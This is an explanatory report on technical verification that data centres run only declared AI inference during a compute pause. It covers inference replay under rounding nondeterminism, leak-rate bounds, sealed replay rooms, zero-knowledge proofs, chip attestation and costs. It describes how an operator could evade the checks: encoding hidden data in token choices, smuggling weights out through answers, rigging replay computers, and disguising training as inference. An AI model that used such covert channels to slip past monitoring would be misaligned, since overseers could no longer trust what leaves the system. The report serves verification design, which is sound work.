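Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt usually differ. A verifier can regenerate the random numbers if it knows the seed that produced them. But answers can differ even when a model always picks its top-scoring token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt on a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers.

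This non-determinism comes from rounding. Chips keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

An AI chip splits each long sum into pieces and adds them in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests it is processing together. The batch size changes constantly with demand. Different orders produce slightly different rounding errors. When two tokens have almost equal scores, these tiny errors can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then be different. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources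 of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a small early difference can change the long chain of steps that follows.

A verifier that treated every mismatch as a violation would constantly accuse honest operators. But if it tolerates mismatches, a dishonest operator can blame rounding for outputs that came from something else, or choose among the acceptable outputs to encode a hidden message.

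### Checking answers that don't match exactly

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to measure how far an answer departs from what the declared model should have generated. The verifier runs the model on the whole recorded prompt and answer, and compares each recorded token with the one the model would have chosen at that position with the same seed. Each choice is based on the recorded text before it, so an early mismatch doesn't throw off the later comparisons. The check also takes fairly little computing time, because a model processes existing text about three to five times faster than it generates new text.

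In the common sampling method that they studied, the program gives each possible token i a total score of

z(i) = ℓ(i) + T·g(i)

where ℓ(i) is the model's own score, g(i) is random noise from the seed and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise matters. The program picks the token with the highest total. The verifier calculates the same totals and records the gap between its own top token and the token in the operator's answer. The gap is zero if the two are the same. Honest rounding errors produce a few small gaps, while the wrong model or settings produce more and larger ones. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

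With a shared seed, over 98% of the tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the method on three models with between 8 and 30 billion weights. They measured accuracy with a score on which 1 means perfect separation of honest and dishonest runs and 0.5 means guessing:

| Hidden change | Approximate evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 300 tokens, for a score above 0.999 |
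| Using the wrong seed | 100–500 tokens on the two smaller models |
| Storing the key-value cache less precisely | 1,000–5,000 tokens on the two smaller models |
| Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | A few thousand tokens, but the standard score failed on the largest model when the honest runs came from several types of chip |

For most of these comparisons, the detector was set to flag no more than 1% of honest batches. A verifier testing 3,000 batches a day this way would get about 30 false alarms a day, so it would need to re-test flagged batches with more tokens or a stricter threshold. Using the same chips and software as the operator also helps. With that setup, the method reliably caught even the small temperature change on the largest model.

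These tests covered changes a company might make by mistake or to save money. They didn't include a model that somebody had trained slightly further, a change that matters more for an inference-only rule. Large changes to the weights should be easy to detect, but very small ones might look like rounding differences. The tests also left out speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

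A second version of DiFR compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally. The operator saves a compressed sample of them while the model runs, and the verifier compares it with a sample from its own re-run. This version detected 4-bit rounding from two tokens and needed 25–75% less data than an earlier method, TOPLOC. However, it shows only that the declared model can produce those activations when it reads the text. An operator could produce the text some other way, run the declared model over it and save valid activations, so the verifier still needs the check on the tokens.

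*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much hidden data could get past such checks. It mainly considers a thief who breaks into a server and smuggles out the model's weights inside ordinary answers, but an operator could smuggle out training results in the same way. On a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, the paper's detector cut the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the text could otherwise carry, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200.

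The paper gives two different false-alarm rates. The rate is below 10⁻², or one in a hundred, in the abstract, but 10⁻²%, or one in ten thousand, in the list of results. Cankaya and colleagues use the lower figure. If that rate applied to each check, 3,000 checks a day would produce about two false alarms a week.

A token from this model can carry at most about 17 bits, so 0.5% is a little under 0.1 bits per token. That is still a lot at a large site. With 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each,

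200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

which is enough to send out a 1 TB model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is fully busy and the operator controls every answer.

The same leak is much less useful for training across racks. It comes to 5 MB a second for the whole site, or about 2.5 KB a second for each of 2,000 racks. That is a fortieth of the tighter cap described earlier. At that rate, one rack would take about four months to send even the compressed 27 GB update from the earlier estimate. So if each rack has its own tap, an imperfect replay restricts the racks more than the caps do. The main danger is that the operator slowly sends out a model or data that it can use at an undeclared site.

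### Making the replay exact

Most of this leak would disappear if the verifier could reproduce every answer exactly. One way is to use software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. This can make inference slower, and published estimates of the cost vary widely:

- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) put the overhead at 61.5% for Thinking Machines' first version and 34.35% for its own.
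- Cankaya, in a later paper, put the loss of output from Thinking Machines' software at about 20%.
- Thinking Machines has since reported a cost of 5% in its production training runs, according to a forum discussion.
- The Chinese company DeepSeek described the overhead in its V4 model as "minimal".

These figures come from different models and set-ups, so they don't measure steady progress. But the last two come from companies that use such software themselves, partly because it makes their training easier to reproduce. That makes a small overhead plausible, though even 5% would matter to a large operator.

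The operator could instead keep its usual software and record the conditions that affect rounding. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested two widely used inference programs on several types of Nvidia chip. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when five things stayed the same: the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size. The content of the other requests in the batch did not affect the results. Of the five conditions, only the batch size changes while the system is running, so it is the only extra number the operator would have to log at each step.

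Some models with heavily rounded weights were an exception. Their software let parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finished, and no one could reproduce that order from a log. Switching to a different routine solved the problem for one of these models. An agreement could keep routines with this problem off the approved list.

The verifier doesn't even need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chip types on ordinary processors. In the most complicated part of a small model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared. The program is slow, but sampling keeps the work manageable. Repeating 3,200 average requests a day on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about three large server processors, or 30 after a tenfold allowance for the imitation. An audit with ten times as many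 requests, each 100,000 tokens long, would take about 4,600. (The paper gives 275 before the allowance, but that leaves out its own assumption that the processors run at 60% of their top speed, which raises the figure to about 460.)

Exact replay could also reveal undeclared requests processed alongside declared ones, because the batch would be larger than the one logged and the rounding errors might differ as a result. But some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, gave identical results, and for prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting the results of processing the prompt. Software that always adds numbers in the same order removes these differences altogether. An agreement that adopts such software to simplify replay would therefore need another way to account for spare capacity.

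The full imitation has worked only on a model with 4 billion weights. Most of the largest models use a different design, mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the model. Cankaya found that several such models gave identical results in repeated runs, and expects the imitation to work on them too. Chips from other makers would need their own versions of the imitation.

Even with exact replay, an operator that could choose the seeds might pick ones whose answers encode a hidden message. To prevent this, the two parties could generate the seeds together, as they do for the random values in the gateway device.

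### Limiting what nobody can explain

Some of the traffic from a data centre will never be exactly reproducible, because machines report temperatures and faults, and engineers log in to make repairs. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a limit on how much unexplained information leaves the data centre.

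All traffic from the operator's machines passes through the verifier's device, which stores commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier picks outputs at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts those outputs well. The better the prediction, the less other information the output can carry.

Information theory provides a way to measure this. If the permitted computation gives a token probability q, the token carries −log₂(q) bits of unexplained information. A token that the replay predicts with certainty carries none, and one to which it gives a 1% chance carries 6.6 bits. Suppose the replay gives one token a 98% chance and two alternatives 1% each, roughly the pattern that Karvonen and colleagues found. The average is then

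0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 6.64 ≈ 0.16 bits per token,

which is close to the figure derived from Rinberg and colleagues' experiments. At this rate, a rack producing 6,200 tokens a second (the average estimated earlier for Google's racks) could leak about 1,000 bits a second, or 11 MB a day.

The parties could add up the unexplained bits from all sources and agree on a limit for the total. An operator that wanted to send more fault reports would then have to make its answers more predictable. This is more flexible than requiring every byte to match, and it gives the parties a single number to negotiate. The proposal suggests three ways to repeat the computation: the operator does it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier does it inside one that the operator controls, or the operator supplies a zero-knowledge proof. The workshop paper only sketches a plan for a prototype.

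The parties would still have to decide how many unexplained bits are too many. At a limit of 11 MB a day, sending a 1 TB model out of a single rack would take about 250 years. The operator also couldn't use a secretly trained model to serve customers on the site, because its answers would fail the replay. But some valuable results are very short. A researcher who secretly tests two training methods needs only one bit to learn which worked better. The gateway's designers acknowledge that taps on outside links can't prevent this, and that the verifier also has to check how the site uses its chips. The verifier would therefore still need memory wipes and the accounting for spare capacity, even if the records were nearly perfect.

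## Checking the records without exposing secrets

Replaying a record requires the model's weights, the inference code and the user's prompt, and an operator can't hand any of these to a rival. Theft would also be more tempting during a pause, because stealing a better model might be the only way to get one. But the verifier can't just take the operator's word that the replayed output matches the record.

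Researchers have proposed four ways to check the records without exposing secrets. Both sides could put computers in a sealed room on the site and replay the records there. The operator could run the replay on its own machines while the verifier checks only how large each job was. The operator could send mathematical proofs about the records and keep the records to itself. Or the AI chips could report what they are running.

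| Method | Operator has to trust | Verifier has to trust | What could leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed room | The room's isolation | Its own computer in the room | Anything in the sampled records, slowly | A heavily guarded room and replay computers |
| Operator's own replay machines | The device that fingerprints the data | The same device, and the isolation of the replay machine | Sizes and timing of jobs | Replay computers, and size limits that exclude much video |
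| Zero-knowledge proofs | The proof software | The proof software | The model's architecture, in most systems | About 100 to over 1,000,000 times the original computation for each proof |
| Chip features | The chip maker | The chip maker and its secret keys | Whatever the chip can report | Little for existing features, years of work for better ones |

### A sealed room with computers from both sides

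Cankaya advises against trying to build a single computer that both governments trust, although that would be the simplest solution. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuitry. Even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Cankaya's room therefore contains at least three small clusters, built from different parts and running different software. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. All the clusters receive the same inputs, and a result leaves the room only if they agree.

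The links into and out of the room matter as much as the computers:

- **Incoming questions.** The verifier's questions arrive from a laser that has no receiver beside it, at a detector that has no laser. The operator watches the fibre through glass splitters to confirm that nothing travels back.
- **Outgoing results.** A rigged computer could hide a message in the timing or the physical properties of its light signal. The operator's equipment therefore converts the light to electricity and back again, and sends the result on at a fixed or random time.
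- **A check on the operator.** The operator's equipment could alter a result on the way out, so another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's computer, which compares it with what it sent.

These optical parts are the only components that both sides need to trust. They are simple enough to inspect, and either side could demand one at any time and take it to a laboratory.

According to *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the design, the verifier's computer is allowed to send out a signed message that the request was within the rules and that the recorded inputs reproduced the recorded output. An inference-only rule needs little more than a yes or no, because matching a program against a list takes no judgement. If the parties also banned certain uses, an AI inspector in the room would have to read conversations. One protocol that Cankaya cites lets the inspector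 answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits the leak to two bits per question. The inspector would also have to resist text written to mislead it.

Some information might still leak through radio signals, sound or the power supply. One published estimate is that physically isolating a data centre could limit these leaks to kilobits a second, for under 1% of the site's cost. At 1 kilobit a second, or about the 11 MB a day considered earlier, a 1 TB model would take about 250 years to leak.

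Compressing the weights reduces this margin. A forum discussion cites research that shrank a model's weights 16-fold with little loss of ability, which would cut the time to 16 years. The researchers guessed that 100-fold compression was feasible, and a thief would then need two and a half years. That is a long time to hide a leak, but a pause could last longer.

Short secrets are much harder to protect. A ten-page description of a new training method, at 3,000 characters a page, would leak in about four minutes, and a 256-bit encryption key in a quarter of a second. Cankaya accepts that the operator's own servers may leak a little, since a few kilobits a second wouldn't support much secret work, but warns that a leak of even a few bits from the room could matter. The room may need only three racks, so the operator can shield and guard it far more heavily than a whole data centre.

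A rigged computer could also leak information by deliberately disagreeing with the others. Cankaya counts one bit for each such fault and proposes an agreed limit on faults. The limit has to be strict, because the choice of which check to spoil also carries information. With 3,000 checks a day, there are about 2^94 ways to choose ten of them, so ten faults a day could reveal a 256-bit key in three days. The parties could release only one verdict for each day's batch, which would cut the leak to about one bit a day, but they would then have to search the batch to trace a real failure.

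Inspectors could also carry secrets out of the room. Cankaya suggests that the operator could require each inspection team to include people from different backgrounds who watch each other. It would also be sensible to destroy any equipment that has held secrets instead of letting the verifier take it away.

The parties would also have to decide how many rooms to build. If every site had its own room, no sensitive data would leave the building, even in encrypted form. A few shared rooms would mean fewer places to guard, but operators would have to send their weights and users' conversations off-site.

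### Replay on the operator's own machines

The operator could avoid the room's main risk by never letting the verifier's computers touch the data. The verifier would then be unable to read the program, so it would need a rule that it can check from outside, such as the compartment rule. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, by Reuter and colleagues, defines it precisely: the recorded traffic has to split into pairs of an input x and an output y, where

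- the size of x is at most a,
- the size of y is at most b, and
- computing y from x takes at most c operations.

The parties choose the limits a, b and c. Anything else the computation uses must come from a copy of the weights and code that the operator fixed in advance with a commitment.

The verifier would pick a pair at random. The operator would load the frozen copy and the input onto a clean, isolated machine and run the job again. A fingerprinting device would hash everything that entered and left the machine, and the verifier would compare the hashes with the taps' records. Because the input has to match the recorded traffic, the operator couldn't add the answer to it. The verifier knows how fast the machine is, so it could limit the computation by limiting the time.

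Both sides have to trust the fingerprinting device, which brings back a small part of the problem of building a shared computer. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway design suggests a solution, in which each side computes the hashes on its own processor and monitors what the other side's processor sends.

Inference passes this test easily. One of the paper's authors gave an example in a forum discussion: a request of a million tokens is about 2 MB of input (at two bytes per token, where the earlier estimate used four). An operator that wanted to pass off training as inference would have to get around all three limits:

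- **Training as one large job.** A run on 1 trillion tokens, which is 30–100 times smaller than a modern one, has about a million times as much input as the request and needs about a million times as much computation.
- **Training as many small jobs.** Each step could read no more text than an ordinary request. But it would have to start from the current state of the training run, which isn't in the frozen copy. For Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, that state is about 10–20 TB, or 5 to 10 million times the size of the request. The step would also have to pass on a new state of the same size.
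- **Rebuilding the state each time.** A job could start from the frozen copy and repeat every earlier step. It would then need all the earlier training data and all the earlier computation, so it would exceed the limits on both.

Compression would not bring training state anywhere near the size of the request. Covenant-72B's developers compressed their updates 146-fold. At that ratio, 10 TB of training state would shrink to about 68 GB, still 34,000 times the size of the request. The paper argues that no frontier training run could pass, even with an algorithm designed for the purpose.

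The argument depends on several assumptions, including that the model is large. At 10 bytes of training state per weight, a 2 MB limit has room for a model with 200,000 weights, which is far too small to worry about. If the parties raised the limit to 2.25 GB to allow an hour of video, a model with 225 million weights would fit. That is still far smaller than frontier models, but large enough for useful experiments.

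The frozen copy of the weights also has to stay unchanged. If an operator could register new weights every day, it could train between registrations, and each day's answers would still replay correctly. The cut-off date for registering weights would prevent this, and the fingerprinting device could enforce it without revealing the weights. The rule for dividing traffic into pairs should also be fixed in advance, because an operator that could choose the division afterwards could hide things more easily.

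Like any replay, the test misses training that sends nothing past the taps, so the verifier would still need memory wipes and near-exact replay. The operator could still generate rollouts to use in training elsewhere.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could tell the verifier as much as a trusted replay without any access to the data. In general, the operator proves that it knows some secret w for which

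C(x, w) = y,

where C is a public computation and x and y are public values. The proof reveals nothing about w beyond what x and y already imply. In this case the public values could be fingerprints, and w would contain the weights, the prompt and the answer. The proof would show that the operator has data matching the fingerprints, and that the listed program produces that answer from that prompt with those weights.

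Proofs of this kind are possible partly because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers. To check that A × B = C, a verifier can pick a random column of numbers r and test whether A(Br) = Cr, a test that a wrong C almost always fails. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check takes about 50 million.

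This shortcut needs exact arithmetic, but AI chips round their results, so an honest operator could fail the test. Most proof systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers first. They prove what the converted model would do, which differs slightly from what the chips did.

Conversion accounts for much of the disagreement about cost. A forum writer who proved the exact rounding of real chips found that a proof took over a million times as long as the original computation. The test used tiny models, and a whole-number version was about ten times cheaper. Larger whole-number systems do much better:

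- *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* measured zkLLM, a system from 2024, at 341 times the plain computation for 1,024 tokens on a 7-billion-weight model, and 249 times for 2,048 tokens.
- Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts a newer system called FlashProve at 71–93 times the time it takes to process the prompt normally.
- *Sable* (2026) gives FlashProve's cost on one H100 as 0.56 trillionths of a second per active weight and token. Ordinary inference takes two operations per weight and token, or about 0.005 trillionths of a second at 40% efficiency. The overhead is then about 110-fold, which roughly agrees with Song's figure.

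*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) finds that a proof could be more than 1,200 times slower if it has to reproduce the chips' rounding. Multiplying an overhead of a few hundred times by 1,200 gives several hundred thousand, so the million-fold figure is plausible for proofs that match the rounding exactly but far too high for proofs that use whole-number arithmetic.

#### Why a million-fold overhead might be bearable

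The operator can wait until the verifier picks a random token and then prove only that one. If proving a token takes a million times as much computing as generating it, an operator that sets aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs can prove one token in a billion. The table applies this rate to 480 trillion tokens a month, about what Google was processing in the spring of 2025.

| Overhead per token | Share of tokens proved | Proofs per month | False tokens needed for a 95% chance of detection |
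|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 4.8 billion | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 480,000 | 3 billion |
| 10,000,000,000 | 1 in 10 trillion | 48 | 30 trillion |

If proofs had a million-fold overhead, a month without a failed proof would rule out false tokens making up more than 0.0006% of the total. When the forum writer suggested this approach, people who replied raised two objections.

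A proof has to cover every token in the conversation so far, so an average context of 10,000 tokens raises the overhead to 10 billion. At that overhead, the operator could falsify about 6% of its output before the verifier had a 95% chance of noticing, as the last row of the table shows.

The forum writer replied that the operator could commit to the key-value cache. A proof would then cover a single step, showing that the stored cache and the latest token produce the next token and the new cache entries. Each step depends on the one before, so random checks along the chain would also test the earlier work.

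This led the forum writer to another problem with the original estimate. A false step can hide data in what it adds to the cache as well as in the token. By an AI model's estimate, these additions take up about 30 KB per token in Kimi K3, compared with a few bytes for the token itself. At that size, a billion false tokens could carry about 30 TB instead of a few gigabytes.

The forum writer still thought 30 TB tolerable. Spread over a month and Google's estimated 30,000 racks, it comes to about 400 bytes a second per rack, far below the tighter traffic cap. But 30 TB is enough for thirty copies of a 1 TB model, and an operator could concentrate the false steps in a few racks. Using 1% of computing power for proofs would cut the total to 3 TB. The 30 TB estimate is also a worst case, since it assumes that everything in the cache could leave the rack.

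The other objection in the replies was that the proof software could contain mistakes. Proof systems turn a program into a long list of equations called a circuit. If the designers leave out a condition, the operator can prove something false with a proof that looks valid. Such mistakes have turned up repeatedly in other uses of zero-knowledge proofs, so both sides should review the circuit before they rely on it. Computer-checked mathematics can help; Song used the proof checker Lean to verify parts of the reasoning behind FlashProve-Next. Two independently written proof systems would give further protection, at extra cost.

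#### How close the systems are to use

Cankaya calculates what existing technology could do at a site with 200,000 chips. zkLLM took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a 13-billion-weight model had processed 2,048 tokens, so a chip can produce about 108 proofs a day. If 100 chips, or 0.05% of the site, produced proofs for a day and none revealed a false request, that would rule out false requests making up more than 0.028% of the total.

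Cankaya expects each proof to need ten times as much computation for a model 100 times larger, because the computation zkLLM needed grew more slowly than model size in its developers' tests. The same assurance would then take 0.5% of the site's computing capacity. Nobody has tested whether this trend holds for models that large. If the computation grew in proportion to model size, the proofs would take 5% of the site's capacity, which operators would probably resist.

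These estimates use whole-number arithmetic, so an honest answer might not match its proof exactly. The forum writer found that this mismatch typically leaves room for about 0.3 bits of hidden information per token. At the earlier estimate of 6,200 tokens a second for an average rack, each rack could leak about 1,900 bits a second.

FlashProve-Next instead works with the chips' own arithmetic and checks randomly chosen pieces of the computation against an allowed rounding error. In tests on five models, it rejected none of about 3.8 million honestly computed blocks and rows. Proving a response from a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds. Song designed the system for customers who suspect a company of swapping in a cheaper model, so its default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation. Lowering that limit to 10% makes a proof take 6.6 times as much work. An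 operator could still falsify nearly a tenth of the computation behind every answer, so an inference-only agreement would need much stricter checks.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time needed to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. The operator commits to the model's internal numbers, then reveals a few that the verifier picks at random. The method relies on the observation that models with sufficiently different outputs also differ internally. The check should therefore expose a different model, but it might miss one that has been only slightly retrained.

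Proofs don't hide everything either. Most proof systems hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture (such as the number of layers), which companies treat as a trade secret. Researchers have hidden the architecture of small image-recognition models, but not yet of large language models. Song points out that if rounding sometimes prevents an honest operator from producing a proof, each failure reveals a little about the hidden numbers.

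*Beyond Training* (2026) rates proofs of inference as "Requires R&D" and found that none of the four vendors it studied offered them. However, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarises a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, calls real-time proofs for frontier models "increasingly plausible" in the coming years. A verifier that checks only samples can wait longer for proofs, but it still needs a system that works at frontier scale and closely matches the chips' arithmetic. Nobody has yet demonstrated both together. Cankaya therefore treats the sealed room as the main plan and proofs as a possible replacement.

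### Asking the chips themselves

Many recent AI chips and processors can already make signed statements about the software they run, a feature called attestation:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes fingerprints of the software that it loads.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints with its key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprints with the approved list.

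Attestation usually comes with confidential computing, which encrypts data in use so that even the machine's owner can't easily read it. Companies already sell this. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's confidential inference service publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, software and system prompt. That is close to what an inference-only agreement needs, and it requires no replay or sealed room. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually have the smallest margins of error of any technical method.

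A signature is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip. If Nvidia gave secret keys to an American operator, the operator could forge statements about chips in its own data centres, and a Chinese verifier couldn't tell. An American verifier would have the same worry about Chinese chips in China. It might trust Nvidia chips there more, but the operator would have physical possession of them and could try to extract the keys. The AViD summary warns that confidential computing offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and that attestation alone is probably not enough against a hostile state. Sealed enclosures would make tampering harder to hide, but they wouldn't help if the manufacturer had cooperated with the operator.

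Current versions of confidential computing are also typically unsuited to the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Song adds that the method requires particular chips and doesn't work on Google's or Amazon's own AI chips.

Chips could also help to show where they are. A trusted computer nearby would send a chip an unpredictable question and time the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes t seconds must come from within

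d = (300,000 km/s × t) ÷ 2.

A reply in 5 milliseconds, for example, comes from within 750 km. This might show that a chip is still in the right region, but not which building it is in or what it is computing. The check also depends on the same secret key, so someone who stole the key could reply from another machine. Inspectors would still have to check serial numbers and seals. Location checks could help keep the register accurate between visits, but they can't find a chip that never responds.

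An operator might also fear that a rival could use the same features to disable its chips. Baker and colleagues recommend particular caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

New hardware could address some of these problems. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a tamper-evident enclosure containing a separate processor that checks the AI chip's work. The processor's design would be public, and inspectors could watch the factory make it. A public design might be easier to trust than a company's secret one, but someone could still secretly sabotage the processor during manufacture.

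Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that purpose-built verification chips would also take six to ten years to design, certify and install. They expect an open design to take longer, because countries would first have to agree on it. A pause that began sooner would have to rely on chips that companies have already installed. Attestation on those chips could provide extra evidence, but rival states would still need a check that doesn't depend on the manufacturer.

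## What it takes to install and run the checks

No data centre runs the full set of checks yet, so the first sites would install equipment that engineers have tried on a few chips at most. A useful yardstick is that the equipment should work with chips operators already own, cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors (ideally less than 1%), and take only weeks or months to install.

The evidence is strongest for retrofitting. Kimpson detected hidden training using a coil around a chip's power cable and 23.4 hours of recordings, without changing the chip. All the cost figures are estimates, and nobody has tested how long installation would take at a large site.

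### Which devices go in first

Some steps need only people and paperwork, while others need devices that nobody makes yet. Delays also do different amounts of damage. If no tap records a site's traffic, the evidence is lost for good, but a verifier can replay recorded traffic months later. The taps should therefore go in before the replay room is ready. A sensible order for one site would be:

1. Before the pause, the operator registers its chips, hands over its wiring plans and submits commitments for the models it wants to keep running.
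2. In the first days, inspectors count and tag the chips, then watch technicians unplug the backend network and seal the ports.
3. Technicians fit taps and traffic caps to the frontend links, and the verifier starts collecting hashes.
4. The operator moves its disks out of the racks, which should cut a memory wipe from about a day to under an hour.
5. Inspectors fit current sensors and spend several days recording approved work.
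6. Both sides bring replay computers to a sealed room and start on the backlog of records.
7. Zero-knowledge proofs take over from the room if they become fast enough.

The operator's own technicians should probably do most of the physical work, because they know the building and a mistake could interrupt service to paying customers. Inspectors would watch, test each device and seal it.

Installation time depends on the number of devices. Suppose a team needs two hours to fit and test one device, and a site with 100,000 chips has 20 teams working eight hours a day. With one device for each rack of 72 chips, the site needs about 1,400 devices and the teams finish in under three weeks. With one for each eight-chip server, it needs 12,500 and the work takes about five months. The two hours is a guess, but the example shows that designs with the equipment at the edge of a rack or a group of racks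 are faster to install.

### What the equipment might cost

Suppose a site with 200,000 chips costs $10 billion, or $50,000 per chip including the building. Suppose also that the operator stores 7,000 TB of traffic a day for six months, at $20 a terabyte, while the replay room is being built. The table combines these assumptions with the estimates from earlier sections, most of which are Cankaya's.

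| Item | Share of the site's cost | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend taps | Under 0.01% | Under $1 million |
| Six months of stored records | About 0.25% | $25 million |
| Replay computers | 0.1–1% | $10–100 million |
| Shielding and physical isolation | Under 1% | Under $100 million |
| Backend taps, if the parties keep those links | 0.2–1.5% | $20–150 million |

The total is at most about 2.3% without backend taps and 3.8% with them. Both figures are well under the 10% target, but a site might miss the 1% target. The table leaves out development, inspectors' pay and the work of moving the disks. No manufacturer has quoted a price for equipment that two rival states would both accept.

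Lost output could cost the operator more. A daily wipe takes up about 3% of a rack's time, and software that makes answers exactly repeatable might reduce output by another 5%. Together they remove about 8% of the site's output, equivalent to idling nearly 16,000 of its chips. If the operator spreads the $10 billion over five years, that lost capacity is worth about $157 million a year. Within two years, the loss would exceed the price of the equipment without backend taps. Logging batch sizes instead of changing the software would avoid most of this loss, if Cankaya's results hold for large models.

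### The prototypes

Amodo is building the closest thing to a working version of the main check. Its pilot puts network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and replays the recorded work using DiFR, the method that tolerates small rounding differences. Separate teams are working on packet hashing, tap design, power analysis and memory wipes. Amodo's description of the pilot gives no results, costs or completion date.

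The pilot could answer some practical questions, such as how often honest work fails a replay under a real load. A single rack can't show whether the system would work across a large site. The pilot would also provide little evidence of how well the checks work against an operator that wants to cheat, because its own operator would want it to succeed.

Amodo has also published a status report that grades the 17 engineering workstreams that taps and replay depend on. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for such checks, gives the totals as four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. These add up to 18, so at least one total must be wrong. Grades for individual workstreams are more useful, and *Fides* and the start-up Lucid Computing between them report 12:

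| Grade | Workstreams |
|---|---|
| Active | Replay algorithms; ways to cope with answers that don't repeat exactly |
| Not started | New types of tap and bandwidth limits; exactly repeatable inference software; reproducible network traffic; attack tests on replay |
| Not on track | Security of the replay computers; reporting of results; checks on tap installation; physical security and audits; devices that catch hidden signals |
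| Uncertain | Memory wipes |

The grade for repeatable software looks harsh because Thinking Machines and DeepSeek already use such software, though neither company built it for inspectors. The other grades fit the published experiments. Researchers have made good progress on the algorithms but much less on the buildings, devices and procedures around them.

Writing more software will only partly close the gap. *Fides* counts six of the 17 workstreams as entirely physical, including optical taps and shielding, and its program directly addresses seven of the others. In one demonstration, a simulated machine hid a training step among its inference work, and random checks caught it in the third of 15 reporting periods. The activity records were synthetic, so the demonstration tested the sampling mathematics and the record-keeping, but not whether a real device would capture everything.

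#### Lucid Computing's test site

Attack tests, in which a red team tries to defeat the checks, are among the least developed parts of the field. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a site the company has set up to run them, with two servers of eight H100 chips each inside a government-funded research institute. The institute runs the red team, which writes its own test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance. Both sides agree on the rules for publication before testing starts, so Lucid can't suppress a bad result.

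The first set-up tests claims about where the chips are, what they are used for and which model they have loaded. A control board starts before the rest of the server, checks the low-level software and signs the power readings. The chips report the loaded model through attestation. A programmable network card and a traffic limiter monitor the data going in and out, and a separate computer compares all these signals with the operator's signed list of jobs.

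Unlike Amodo's pilot, Lucid Computing's design records measurements of traffic but not its contents, so nobody can replay the work later. It also relies on attestation, which a rival state might not accept. Lucid plans to develop replay prototypes for the red team to attack as well.

One of the targets is to estimate computation from power readings with an error of no more than 10%. At a site with 200,000 chips, a 10% error could hide the work of 20,000 chips, and those chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 35 hours, so the estimate can only support other evidence. The other targets are to detect unauthorised movement of the chips, detect traffic above the agreed limits, and fix every serious software flaw the red team finds.

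The project is due to take 18 months, and Lucid Computing's announcement contains no test results. Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster and that the system is not good enough for a treaty. Nobody has worked out how to expand the system from two servers to 100,000 chips, and Lucid expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices and the checks on their installation.

### If a pause began before the tools were ready

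Taps for copper cables are at least a year from production, and proof-of-work methods could take two to six years. A government that wanted a pause next month would have to switch data centres off or rely on inspectors instead.

#### Switching off and reopening in stages

A shutdown needs no new technology. Inspectors can seal the main power switches, and satellites can monitor the cooling plants for activity. Unlike an inference-only rule, a shutdown also stops a data centre from generating rollouts for a hidden training site or running AI models that do research.

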